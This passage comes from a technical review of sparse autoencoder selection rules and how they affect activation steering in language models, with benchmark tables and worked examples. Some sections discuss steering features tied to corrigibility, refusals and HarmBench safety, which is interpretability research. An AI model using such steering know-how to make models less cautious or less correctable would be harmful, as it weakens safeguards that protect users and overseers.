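$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

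Here $A$ is accuracy, and the ideal comes from a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the classifiers for other classes don't. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Target k | SCR, Top-K | SCR, SoftSAE | TPP, Top-K | TPP, SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
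| 20 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.108 | 0.139 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 80 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 160 | 0.114 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| 320 | 0.131 | 0.178 | 0.174 | 0.250 |

SoftSAE is clearly ahead on both measures only at k = 320. Because both SAEs use hard selection by then, the difference must come from the features they learned and how many they activate on each input. A Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its features in a hierarchy, had a higher SCR than SoftSAE at every k. SoftSAE took about six hours to train on Gemma activations, compared with two and a half for the other SAEs.

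### Sparsemax

A rule can also be soft and still produce exact zeros. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, use a function called sparsemax. Their SAE resembles an attention layer in a transformer. It compares the input with a list of learned concept vectors to get the scores $u$, and it derives the decoder directions from the same concept vectors. Sparsemax then finds the closest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1:

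$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(u) = \arg\min_{p \ge 0,\; \sum_i p_i = 1} \lVert p - u \rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \max(u_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

This is a soft threshold whose position, $\tau$, the SAE recalculates for every input so that the weights add up to 1. If $r$ features are active, $\tau$ equals the sum of their scores minus 1, divided by $r$. There is no k to choose. Many features share the weight when their scores are close together, but a feature whose score is well above the rest gets all of it.

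The result depends on the scale of the scores. With the original example scores, feature 1 would get all the weight because it leads by a full unit. Dividing the scores by 5 gives 1.00, 0.80, 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.02, for which $\tau$ is 0.467 and three features are active. The table shows what happens as the researcher raises feature 4's score:

| Feature 4's score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
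|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (unedited) | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

Here the selection stays soft after training because the same function is still used. Feature 4 still has a dead zone of 0.227, but beyond it the feature rises continuously from zero, and feature 3 falls gradually to zero instead of dropping abruptly.

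However, the edit is less selective than additive steering, because steering towards one concept weakens every other active concept, whether or not they are related. While four features are active, raising feature 4's score by one unit would add 0.75 to its weight and subtract 0.25 from each of the others. The activation vector therefore moves along feature 4's decoder direction minus the average decoder direction of all four active features.

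The weights also always sum to 1. If every score in the example doubled, the weights would become 0.7, 0.3 and zeros, so the code would get sparser but its total would stay the same. No feature can exceed 1, and once feature 4 reaches that limit, raising its score further has no effect. A researcher could still clamp it to a higher value after selection, but that bypasses sparsemax.

Wang and colleagues report lower reconstruction error with sparsemax than with Top-K on GPT-2 small. On web text, the normalised error was 0.005 against 0.014 with 3,072 features, and 0.039 against 0.055 with 24,576. Oddly, doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 features made the sparsemax error more than seven times as large and also sharply raised Top-K's error, so some of the differences may reflect how well individual training runs went. The comparison also omits the number of active features, and an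 SAE that activates more features can usually reconstruct better. The smooth response to an edit follows from the formula, but Wang and colleagues tested reconstruction and image classification, not steering.

### Leaky Top-K

An earlier method, Leaky Top-K, keeps the k largest activations and scales the rest down so that none exceeds a small constant ε. Quaisley described it in a forum post, *Research Report*, about SAEs trained on OthelloGPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

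The leak is part of the finished SAE, so it does affect an edit before selection. But if ε is 0.1 in the six-feature example, feature 4's activation rises only from 0.04 to 0.1 before it jumps to 3.0. The dead zone becomes a very shallow slope, and the jump is almost as large as before.

Quaisley counted how many features could each identify the state of a particular square, such as whether it was empty, out of 180 possibilities. The best leaky SAE had 45 such features, the best ordinary Top-K SAE 34, and the SAE with an L1 penalty 29. The leaky SAEs had no dead features, while 15.1% of the features in the best ordinary Top-K SAE were dead. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork and treats the results only as a reason for further study. They suggest that a leak may help training, but they provide little evidence about steering.

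### Keeping negative activations

The designs above all produce activations of zero or more. *AbsTopK* drops that restriction. In the sparse-coding framework from the previous section, the best solution is then to keep the k scores with the largest absolute value, along with their signs:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

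The motivation for signed codes is that many concepts have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If a model represents such a concept along a single axis, a non-negative SAE needs two features with opposite decoder directions to cover both ends, and it may learn only one of them. A signed code needs only one feature, whose sign indicates which end is present. *AbsTopK* shows a feature that activates positively on "man" and negatively on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

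With signed codes, a multiplier can push different tokens in opposite directions. Doubling this feature's activation after selection would push "man" further towards male and "woman" further towards female, and multiplying by −1 would swap them. To push every token towards the same end, the researcher has to clamp the feature or add its decoder direction.

A signed code does not make an edit before selection any smoother. Suppose feature 6 in the example has a score of −3.5 instead of 0.1. AbsTopK with k = 3 then keeps features 1, 2 and 6 and drops feature 3. The researcher now tries to move feature 6 gradually from its negative end to its positive end:

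| Feature 6's edited score | Activation of feature 6 | Activation of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| −3.1 | −3.1 | 0 |
| −2.9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |

The dead zone now lies in the middle of the axis and is 6.0 wide, twice the selection boundary, with a jump at each end. The researcher can reach strongly male and strongly female but nothing in between, and feature 3 switches on and off as they move along the axis. A signed version of JumpReLU, which the paper leaves for future work, would also have two jumps because of its hard threshold on each side. A signed soft threshold would remove the jumps but still leave a flat stretch in the middle.

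### How AbsTopK performed

The main steering test in *AbsTopK* tried to make two language models safer without making them less capable. It measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Higher is better on both. The SAE methods clamped a feature. The difference-of-means method added a vector computed from labelled examples, which earlier work had often found to steer better than SAEs. Each cell gives MMLU first and HarmBench second:

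| Model and layer | Unsteered | JumpReLU | Top-K | AbsTopK | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.2 / 69.8 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

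AbsTopK beat Top-K and JumpReLU on both measures in all four settings. Its safety gains over Top-K were small, between 0.4 and 3.1 points. The difference was clearer in side effects on Gemma, where Top-K steering lowered MMLU by 3.1 to 3.7 points and AbsTopK steering lowered it by 0.9 to 1.2. AbsTopK was slightly less safe than difference of means in three of the four settings and preserved as much general ability or slightly more.

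This is useful evidence that AbsTopK features can steer well, but the test only required control in one direction, towards safety. It doesn't show that the same feature could also make a model less cautious by a chosen amount. The table also gives only one result per method in each setting, so it can't show whether the response changed smoothly as strength increased.

The paper also ran six benchmarks on two layers in each of four models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the average of the eight scores, with higher values better throughout:

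| Benchmark | What it tests | Top-K | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Deleting features for an irrelevant attribute makes a biased classifier fairer | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TPP | Deleting features for one class affects only that class | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Unlearning | Clamping features removes hazardous biology knowledge but not general knowledge | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Absorption | A feature for a word's first letter doesn't lose cases to more specific features | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
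| RAVEL | Editing one fact about something, such as a city's country, leaves its other facts alone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Sparse probing | A few features are enough to identify topics, languages or sentiment | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

AbsTopK scored higher than Top-K in 41 of the 48 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. The largest gains were on SCR and TPP, where it scored higher in all 16 comparisons, although Chanin's audit called SCR into question. On the other four benchmarks, its average advantage was only about 0.02 to 0.03.

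These scores don't isolate the benefit of representing opposites together. All the SAEs had the same number of features, but each AbsTopK feature can push in two directions instead of one, so AbsTopK had twice as many directions available for reconstruction, even if the two ends of a feature were unrelated. A Top-K SAE with twice as many features would have been a fairer comparison.

The number of active features may have differed too. The experiments set k to 76 for GPT-2 small and 230 for Gemma, about a tenth of the activation vector's length. Huang and colleagues found that a large k can exceed the number of positive scores, in which case a Top-K SAE with ReLU uses fewer than k features. AbsTopK would still use all k.

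### Steering vectors with negative components

Attempts to explain steering vectors with SAEs also support signed codes. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. They used 340 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt ended with the corrigible answer and the other with a neutral or opposing one. They computed the vector by averaging the difference between the paired prompts' activations at the answer, then ran it through a Gemma Scope SAE to see which features it consisted of.

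Because the steering vector is made by subtraction, it should contain a negative amount of any feature that is more active on the opposing answers. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either kind of prompt were more active on the opposing ones. The SAE can't output negative activations, so its decomposition set these features to zero and made them look irrelevant.

An SAE can also represent a negative component of one feature as a positive activation of another. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the opposing answers and not on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector pointed away from its direction. Feature 3517 has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004, so the vector pointed towards it. The SAE therefore included feature 3517 in its decomposition of the vector, although the feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

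A signed code could represent the negative amount of feature 14004, but it would not fix another problem that Mayne and colleagues found. The steering vector has a much smaller norm than a normal activation vector, so the encoder's constant offsets dominate the scores. Feature 4888 had an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Scaling up the steering vector did not help, because subtracting one activation from another had removed components that all normal activations share and the offsets are meant to cancel. An AbsTopK encoder with learned offsets could have the same problem.

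Mayne and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems with a non-negative SAE by encoding the two prompts separately and subtracting one code from the other. The SAE then receives only normal activations, and the difference can contain negative values. So their results show that steering vectors need signed coefficients, but not that the SAE's own activations must be signed. They left testing this method to future work.

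### The case for one direction per feature

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the sparse code at one layer to predict the sparse code at the next, so that a researcher can follow a feature through the model. They select the largest signed scores rather than the largest absolute values, so that an active feature never writes in the direction opposite to its decoder direction. In their view, this keeps each feature's meaning tied to one direction.

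Their concern is plausible because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, not to learn meaningful opposites. An AbsTopK SAE could save space by using one feature for two unrelated concepts if their directions were roughly opposite and they rarely occurred together. A researcher who turned that feature down to reduce one concept would then introduce the other. Top-K training never uses the negative side of a feature, so that side doesn't acquire a second meaning, but subtracting the decoder direction still may not produce the opposite concept.

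Kaneko and colleagues still steer both ways. They build a steering vector by subtracting average feature activations on negative examples from those on positive examples, much as Mayne and colleagues suggest. During steering, they add a multiple of it to the code after selection:

$$z' = z + \alpha v$$

Both $v$ and α can be negative, so the edited code can contain negative activations although the encoder never produces them.

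They tested this by steering generated text towards positive and negative sentiment. To compare methods fairly, they set each method's strength so that steering changed the model's next-token predictions by the same average amount. In GPT-2 Large, the average shift in the probability of positive sentiment was 0.162 for an ordinary Top-K SAE and 0.197 for their method. Two-way steering thus doesn't require signed selection. However, the measure averages the absolute shifts in the two directions, so one direction could have worked much better than the other without lowering the score. They also did not report results for a version of their method that selects by absolute value.

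The disagreement is about whether the negative side of a signed feature usually means the opposite of its positive side. The man and woman example shows that it can, but one feature can't show how often it does. Researchers could test this by randomly sampling AbsTopK features, collecting the texts with the strongest positive and negative activations for each, and asking raters who don't know the method whether the two sets are opposites. If most are opposites, a signed feature gives researchers a meaningful axis to steer along. If most are unrelated, the benchmark gains probably come from the extra directions, and a larger non-negative dictionary would be safer.

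## Whether the sparsity rule changes steering results

*AbsTopK* beat Top-K in most of its tests, but its main steering experiment gave only one result per method in each setting. A larger study covers 90 SAEs and five selection rules. It uses the scoring from the AxBench benchmark, which keeps only the best strength for each concept, so it can show which rule steers better at its best strength but not which one gives more gradual control.

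### How AxBench scores steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested how well different methods make a model bring a given concept into its replies. They worked with two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, and for each layer they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they sampled 10 general-purpose instructions and steered the model while it wrote replies of up to 128 tokens. A language model then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

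$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. Three ratings of 2 give a score of 2, and a fluent, relevant reply that only partly expresses the concept scores 1.5. The lowest score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1.

For SAEs, the edit was additive. Wu and colleagues multiplied the feature's largest known activation by a steering factor and added that many units of the decoder direction. They tried 14 factors, picked the one with the best average score on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. The averages over all four layers include:

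| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

No reply can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one SAE-steered reply in six scored above zero, even at the strength that had worked best. Wu and colleagues blame this partly on the feature labels, which often describe particular tokens instead of broader ideas. Choosing the feature that best detects each concept in labelled examples did not help (0.157), but later work has raised SAE scores by choosing features in other ways.

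Every SAE used JumpReLU, so these results are not evidence about Top-K. They also provide little evidence about graded control. Suppose one feature scores 1.5 at every strength from 1 to 5, and another scores 1.5 at strength 2 but zero at all others. Both would get a final score of 1.5. The second feature's narrow usable range would lower its final score only if no tested strength fell within that range, or if the range differed between the two sets of instructions.

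Wu and colleagues separately plotted the average concept and instruction ratings as the steering factor changed. Stronger steering steadily reduced relevance to the instruction for every method. The concept rating rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but rose almost throughout in the later ones. These averages cover hundreds of concepts, so they could hide abrupt changes in individual features.

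### Ninety SAEs with five selection rules

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, it combined five selection rules with six sparsity levels, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. It then steered additively with 100 labelled features sampled from each SAE, using AxBench's scoring with six strengths instead of 14.

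The table gives the average score over the six sparsity levels. The first number in each cell is for the sampled features, and the second is for a subset that the researchers selected for its effect on the model's predictions:

| Selection rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.142 / 0.301 | 0.192 / 0.325 | 0.174 / 0.300 |
| BatchTopK | 0.133 / 0.516 | 0.194 / 0.464 | 0.161 / 0.353 |
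| JumpReLU | 0.131 / 0.238 | 0.155 / 0.448 | 0.113 / 0.258 |
| ReLU | 0.142 / 0.280 | 0.183 / 0.364 | 0.140 / 0.393 |
| Gated | 0.117 / 0.303 | 0.132 / 0.395 | 0.122 / 0.143 |

(For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-9B, the paper also gives 0.424 in another comparison.)

Before feature selection, Top-K tied for first on Gemma-2-2B, came first on Gemma-2-9B and trailed the leader by 0.002 on Qwen. If Top-K training produced worse decoder directions for steering, Top-K should have scored lower here. After feature selection, Top-K dropped to third on Gemma-2-2B, last on Gemma-2-9B and third on Qwen, while BatchTopK scored highest on two of the three models.

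The second ranking is less reliable because of how the researchers selected features. They amplified each feature tenfold after the neutral opening "From my experience," and measured the change in

$$C_1 = -\log p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token. They ranked features by this change, formed several subsets, some with only one to five features in each direction, and kept the best-scoring subset for each SAE. The best of several small averages is partly a matter of luck, and an SAE whose features vary widely has more to gain from the procedure. The researchers tested whether their way of selecting features was significantly better than the alternatives, but they report no such test between selection rules.

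If BatchTopK's lead is real, it probably arose because training with BatchTopK and JumpReLU produced different features. BatchTopK's selection rule can't have caused the lead during steering, because additive edits bypass that rule. A trained BatchTopK SAE also uses a fixed hard threshold, much like JumpReLU, yet BatchTopK scored 0.516 on Gemma-2-2B and JumpReLU scored 0.238.

Each SAE was also judged on its own features and labels, so some may have had easier concepts. One feature for the symbol pi in mathematical expressions had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another, labeled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Almost any sentence contains such words, so a vague label may be easier to satisfy whether or not the feature gives useful control.

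The choice of features affected the score more than the choice of rule. Averaged over the three models, feature selection raised the score from 0.149 to 0.339. An older selection method, which favours features that promote their own associated tokens, reached 0.260, so the improvement over that method is about 30%. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% appears to be the difference between the two methods' average percentage gains over unselected features (127.6% and 75.1%).

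### Interpretability as a guide to steering

One argument for Top-K is that it makes features easier to interpret. The researchers used the 90 SAEs to test whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which passages would activate it. They compared this score with steering performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE in every pair steers better, −1 if it steers worse in every pair, and 0 if the two outcomes are equally common.

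The paper's two versions report different correlations because they compare interpretability with different quantities:

| Interpretability compared with | Version | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before feature selection | Both | 0.298 | 0.159 to 0.419 |
| Score after feature selection | ICLR 2026 | 0.082 | −0.056 to 0.224 |
| Percentage gain from feature selection | October 2025 | −0.069 | −0.202 to 0.067 |

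A correlation of 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. After feature selection, the figure was about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The percentage gain in the first version is a poor measure for this purpose. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100%, although both rose by 0.20. More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, so dividing by the starting score lowers the correlation. The final version avoids this by using the score itself.

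The correlation between interpretability and steering also varied with sparsity. Before feature selection, it was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features, 0.18 with about 160 or 320, and −0.22 with about 520. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the first is clearly different from zero. After feature selection, interpretability still clearly predicted steering only for Top-K, with a correlation of 0.47. This was the strongest of 14 subgroup results, so it could be due to chance.

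Selecting features by interpretability also failed to improve steering consistently. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of features lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen.

SAEs that reconstructed the model's activations better, as measured by explained variance, had slightly lower steering scores (correlation −0.195). Better reconstruction was the main reason for replacing Top-K with BatchTopK or JumpReLU, so this result gives little ground for expecting those replacements' advantage to carry over to steering. However, SAEs with more active features also reconstruct better, so the correlation may partly show that sparser SAEs steered better.

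### Sparsity apart from the selection rule

Comparing Top-K with other sparse rules doesn't test whether sparsity itself helps. One way to isolate it is to keep a ReLU encoder and compare an L1 penalty on the activations with an L2 penalty. In the simplified sparse-coding problem from earlier, the L2 version is

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z-u\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert_2^2, \qquad z_i = \frac{\max(u_i,0)}{1+\lambda}.$$

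L2 divides every positive score by the same number, so unlike L1 it sets none of them to zero. With λ = 1, the six scores 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1 become 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05 under L2. All six features are active, compared with four under L1. Neither rule has a jump, so a jump at the selection boundary could not explain any difference in steering between the two SAEs.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, argue for sparsity using ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. They edit attention queries, the vectors that determine which other tokens a position draws information from. They reason that dense activations mix many factors, so an edit aimed at one disturbs the others, while a sparse code concentrates the edit on a few features. They report that their method matched or outperformed steering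 on the dense queries. But leaving out the SAE changes more than sparsity, so an SAE trained with L2 is a closer control than dense queries.

One of their tasks gives the model a map of a grid with walls and asks for a path to a goal. They steer towards short, long or safe paths, where a safe path has few cells next to a wall. For each target they compute a prototype $c_k$, the average SAE code of examples of that kind. They then move the code $z$ of the model's first answer towards the target prototype $c_T$ in small steps:

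$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z \log P(T \mid z), \qquad P(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

The gradient is $2\left(c_T - \sum_j P(j \mid z)\, c_j\right)$, which shrinks to zero as the code becomes clearly closest to the target. The process stops when the gradient is small. Although η is called the steering strength, it sets the size of each step, and the total edit also depends on where the code started and how many steps it needed.

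Unlike most of the studies here, this one measured responses over a range of steering strengths. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas plotted two quantities against the strength η: task success and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, which measures how much the edit distorts the model's predictions. When they edited the residual stream, distortion rose quickly while gains in success shrank. Editing queries achieved similar success with much less distortion. This supports a wider usable range for queries, but it doesn't test selection rules because the comparison is between places to make the edit.

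### Keeping Top-K and changing the training

The experiments in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* hold the selection rule fixed. The researchers trained Top-K SAEs with k = 40 on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with and without an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights, which is separate from the activation penalties discussed above. They kept every decoder direction at length 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder.

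They sampled 300 features from each SAE and added five units of each feature's decoder direction while the model responded to three prompts. Another language model compared the steered and unsteered texts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change in how the text related to the feature's concept and 4 or 5 counted as a success. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty (57 of 900 texts) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

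The denominators differ because the researchers excluded 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 features, which had no valid explanation. All 300 features from the ordinary SAE had one. If all 115 excluded features had failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference. The doubling therefore applies to features with an explanation, which may be the ones a researcher would want to use.

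The penalty also left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. Even at a 6.3% success rate, the larger dictionary probably contains more features that work. The researchers suspect that much of the penalty's benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary. If so, an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might steer equally well, but they did not train one. The benefit doesn't seem to come from more nearly orthogonal decoder directions, because the average absolute cosine similarity between live features was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 with it.

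So training choices other than the selection rule may change steering results considerably. This makes it harder to attribute differences in steering results to the selection rule when the SAEs also differ in penalties, dead features or training settings.

The main experiment used a single strength, 5, so it can't show how the penalty changed the strength-response curve. The penalty might have made steering more effective at every strength, or it might have moved the curve's best point closer to 5. The fixed strength also suited the success measure, because in the preliminary tests it often gave more ratings of 4 or 5 than scaled strengths did.

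### Why one nominal strength misleads

The same steering factor can produce different edits in different SAEs. Suppose a concept contributes at most 20 units to the activation vector. A Top-K feature might have a maximum activation of 20, while a ReLU feature with the same decoder direction reaches only 16 because the L1 penalty shrinks it. With AxBench's scaling, a factor of 2 adds 40 units in the Top-K SAE and 32 in the ReLU SAE. The Top-K feature would look more powerful at that factor even though the two directions are identical.

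A more extreme example shows how the ranking can reverse. Take the earlier model of refusals, in which a push of $s$ units gives a refusal probability of $1/(1+e^{4-s})$, and suppose the text becomes incoherent when the push exceeds 10 units. SAEs A and B have the same decoder direction, but each unit of nominal strength pushes half as far in B:

| Nominal strength | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
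| 4 | 50% refusals | 12% refusals |
| 8 | 98% refusals | 50% refusals |
| 12 | Incoherent | 88% refusals |
| 16 | Incoherent | 98% refusals |

A and B offer exactly the same control, but a researcher using B has to double every strength setting to match A. When both are used at the same setting, A seems to steer better at a strength of 4 and B at 12.

Now suppose that both SAEs push equally far, but B's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the direction that causes refusals. At a strength of 4, the refusal rates are again 50% for A and 12% for B. This time the difference matters, because the part of B's push that goes in other directions still counts towards the 10-unit limit. B can reach a refusal rate of only 73% before the text breaks down, while A can reach more than 99%. A test at one strength can't distinguish this disadvantage from a harmless difference in units.

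AxBench avoids the problem of units by finding the best strength for each concept, but it discards the results at other strengths. Another solution is to match edits by their overall effect on the model and compare the target behaviour at each matched level. Kaneko and colleagues did this at one level, giving every method the same average effect on next-token predictions.

### How much the matching method matters

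Researchers can match edits by their length or by their effect on the output, and the two methods sometimes lead to different conclusions. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In their main task, two sentences differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, so one should continue with "is" and the other with "are". They took the difference between the two sentences' activations for a fixed group of 6 or 12 SAE features, decoded it and added the result to the model's activations on one sentence. They counted a transfer if the model then preferred the other sentence's verb.

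The comparison varied only the feature activations, keeping the language model, decoder, feature group and sentence pair fixed. The reference activations came from the SAE's encoder. The alternative set came from optimising the values of the encoder's active features, keeping them non-negative, to reconstruct the model's activation at least as well as the encoder did. The two edits therefore combined the same decoder directions in different proportions.

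To match by length, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the second edit until its total length equalled the reference edit's. To match by output, they rescaled it until it changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount as the reference, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_\alpha) = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_\alpha(t)},$$

where $p_0$ gives the probabilities without the edit and $p_\alpha$ the probabilities with an edit scaled by α.

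On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the reference edit produced 175 transfers. With matched lengths, the second edit failed to produce 11 of these but produced one on another input, so the conclusion changed for 12 inputs, or about 4%. With matched KL, no conclusion changed. The average difference between the two edits' effects on the verb logits was 0.181 with matched lengths and 0.021 with matched KL.

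Neither method was best everywhere. In a small test with 24 inputs where the model chose between "himself" and "herself", matching the edit's length separately at each token position left an average gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 when matching KL and 0.085 when matching total length.

Edits of equal length can also differ much more than they did in the Llama test. Zhang and colleagues constructed alternative activations for Gemma-2-9B that reconstructed the input at least as well as the encoder's. The resulting edits had the same length as the reference edit at every position but pointed as little as possible in its direction. The outcome differed from the reference on 77 of 478 inputs, and matching KL reduced this to 8. These were deliberate worst cases, but they show that good reconstruction and equal length don't guarantee a similar effect.

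The study does not compare selection rules. Comparisons between SAEs trained under different rules are probably more sensitive to the matching method, because the SAEs differ in both decoder directions and activations. The main tests also did not measure a strength-response curve, since each one matched a single reference strength. In a side analysis at several strengths, gaps stayed small where matching succeeded, but matching succeeded less often at higher strengths.

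Matching KL divergence also makes agreement partly automatic, because the divergence includes the probabilities of the two verbs whose ranking decides the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues excluded both verbs from the calculation, the average gap on the Llama inputs rose only slightly, to 0.029, and two transfers were lost. In the "himself" and "herself" task, excluding the two answers made the gap larger than with no matching.

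Matching KL on each input requires running the model on that input several times, so the strength can't be set in advance. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing one scaling factor using other inputs and applying it to all the constructed edits. On Gemma-2-9B, the average gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and it grew on 216 of 346 inputs. Matching by output is therefore useful for comparing edits afterwards, but a strength that equalises two edits on average can still be wrong for most inputs.

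## Setting the strength of an edit

Anyone steering a model has to choose a strength before seeing its effect. Several designs help with that choice without retraining the SAE. Some express the strength in better units or search for a good value. Others vary the strength over the course of a text or adjust it in response to what the model is doing.

### Units of strength

In additive steering, the simplest unit is the raw coefficient α. If the decoder direction has length 1, α is the length of the push. But the same push can be gentle in one layer and overwhelming in another, depending on how long the activation vector already is. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and found that the vector's average length roughly equals the layer's number. A coefficient of 8.5 therefore means something different in each layer:

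| Layer | Typical length of the activation vector | Push as a share of that length | Coefficient with the same share in layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 283% | 42.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 121% | 18.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 57% | 8.5 |
| 27 | 27 | 31% | 4.7 |

For the feature that Louapre steered in layer 15, coefficients below 5 had almost no effect, 8.5 worked best, and values well above 10 produced gibberish. If the effect depends on the coefficient's share of the vector's length, 8.5 would have almost no effect in layer 27 and would make the text incoherent in layer 7. This is an extrapolation, because the full search covered only layer 15.

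Coefficients transfer even less well between models. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered the 16th layer of two models with the largest coefficients that kept the text fluent. These were between 30 and 35 for Gemma-2-2B and between 2.5 and 4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Dividing the coefficient by the typical length of the layer's activation vectors removes much of this difference:

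$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Strength is also commonly given as a multiple of the feature's largest known activation. For the Llama feature that maximum was 4.77, so the best coefficient was about 1.8 times the maximum. Golden Gate Claude used ten times the maximum. In Llama, that would be a coefficient of about 48, more than three times the length of the activation vector. Louapre found that values above 20 almost always gave gibberish.

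He could not explain why Claude still worked at such a high multiple. The Llama feature's maximum is about a third of the typical vector length, and the bridge feature's maximum in Claude may be a smaller fraction. If it were 5%, ten times the maximum would be half the typical length, close to the best value in Llama.

A change of units doesn't widen the usable range. Its benefit is a better, though still rough, first guess.

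### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre wanted to build an open-source version of Golden Gate Claude, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. He looked for features on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features and steering with them. Layer 15 had one clear Eiffel Tower feature, number 21576.

His first trials on the website showed that the right strength depends on the prompt. When he asked "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

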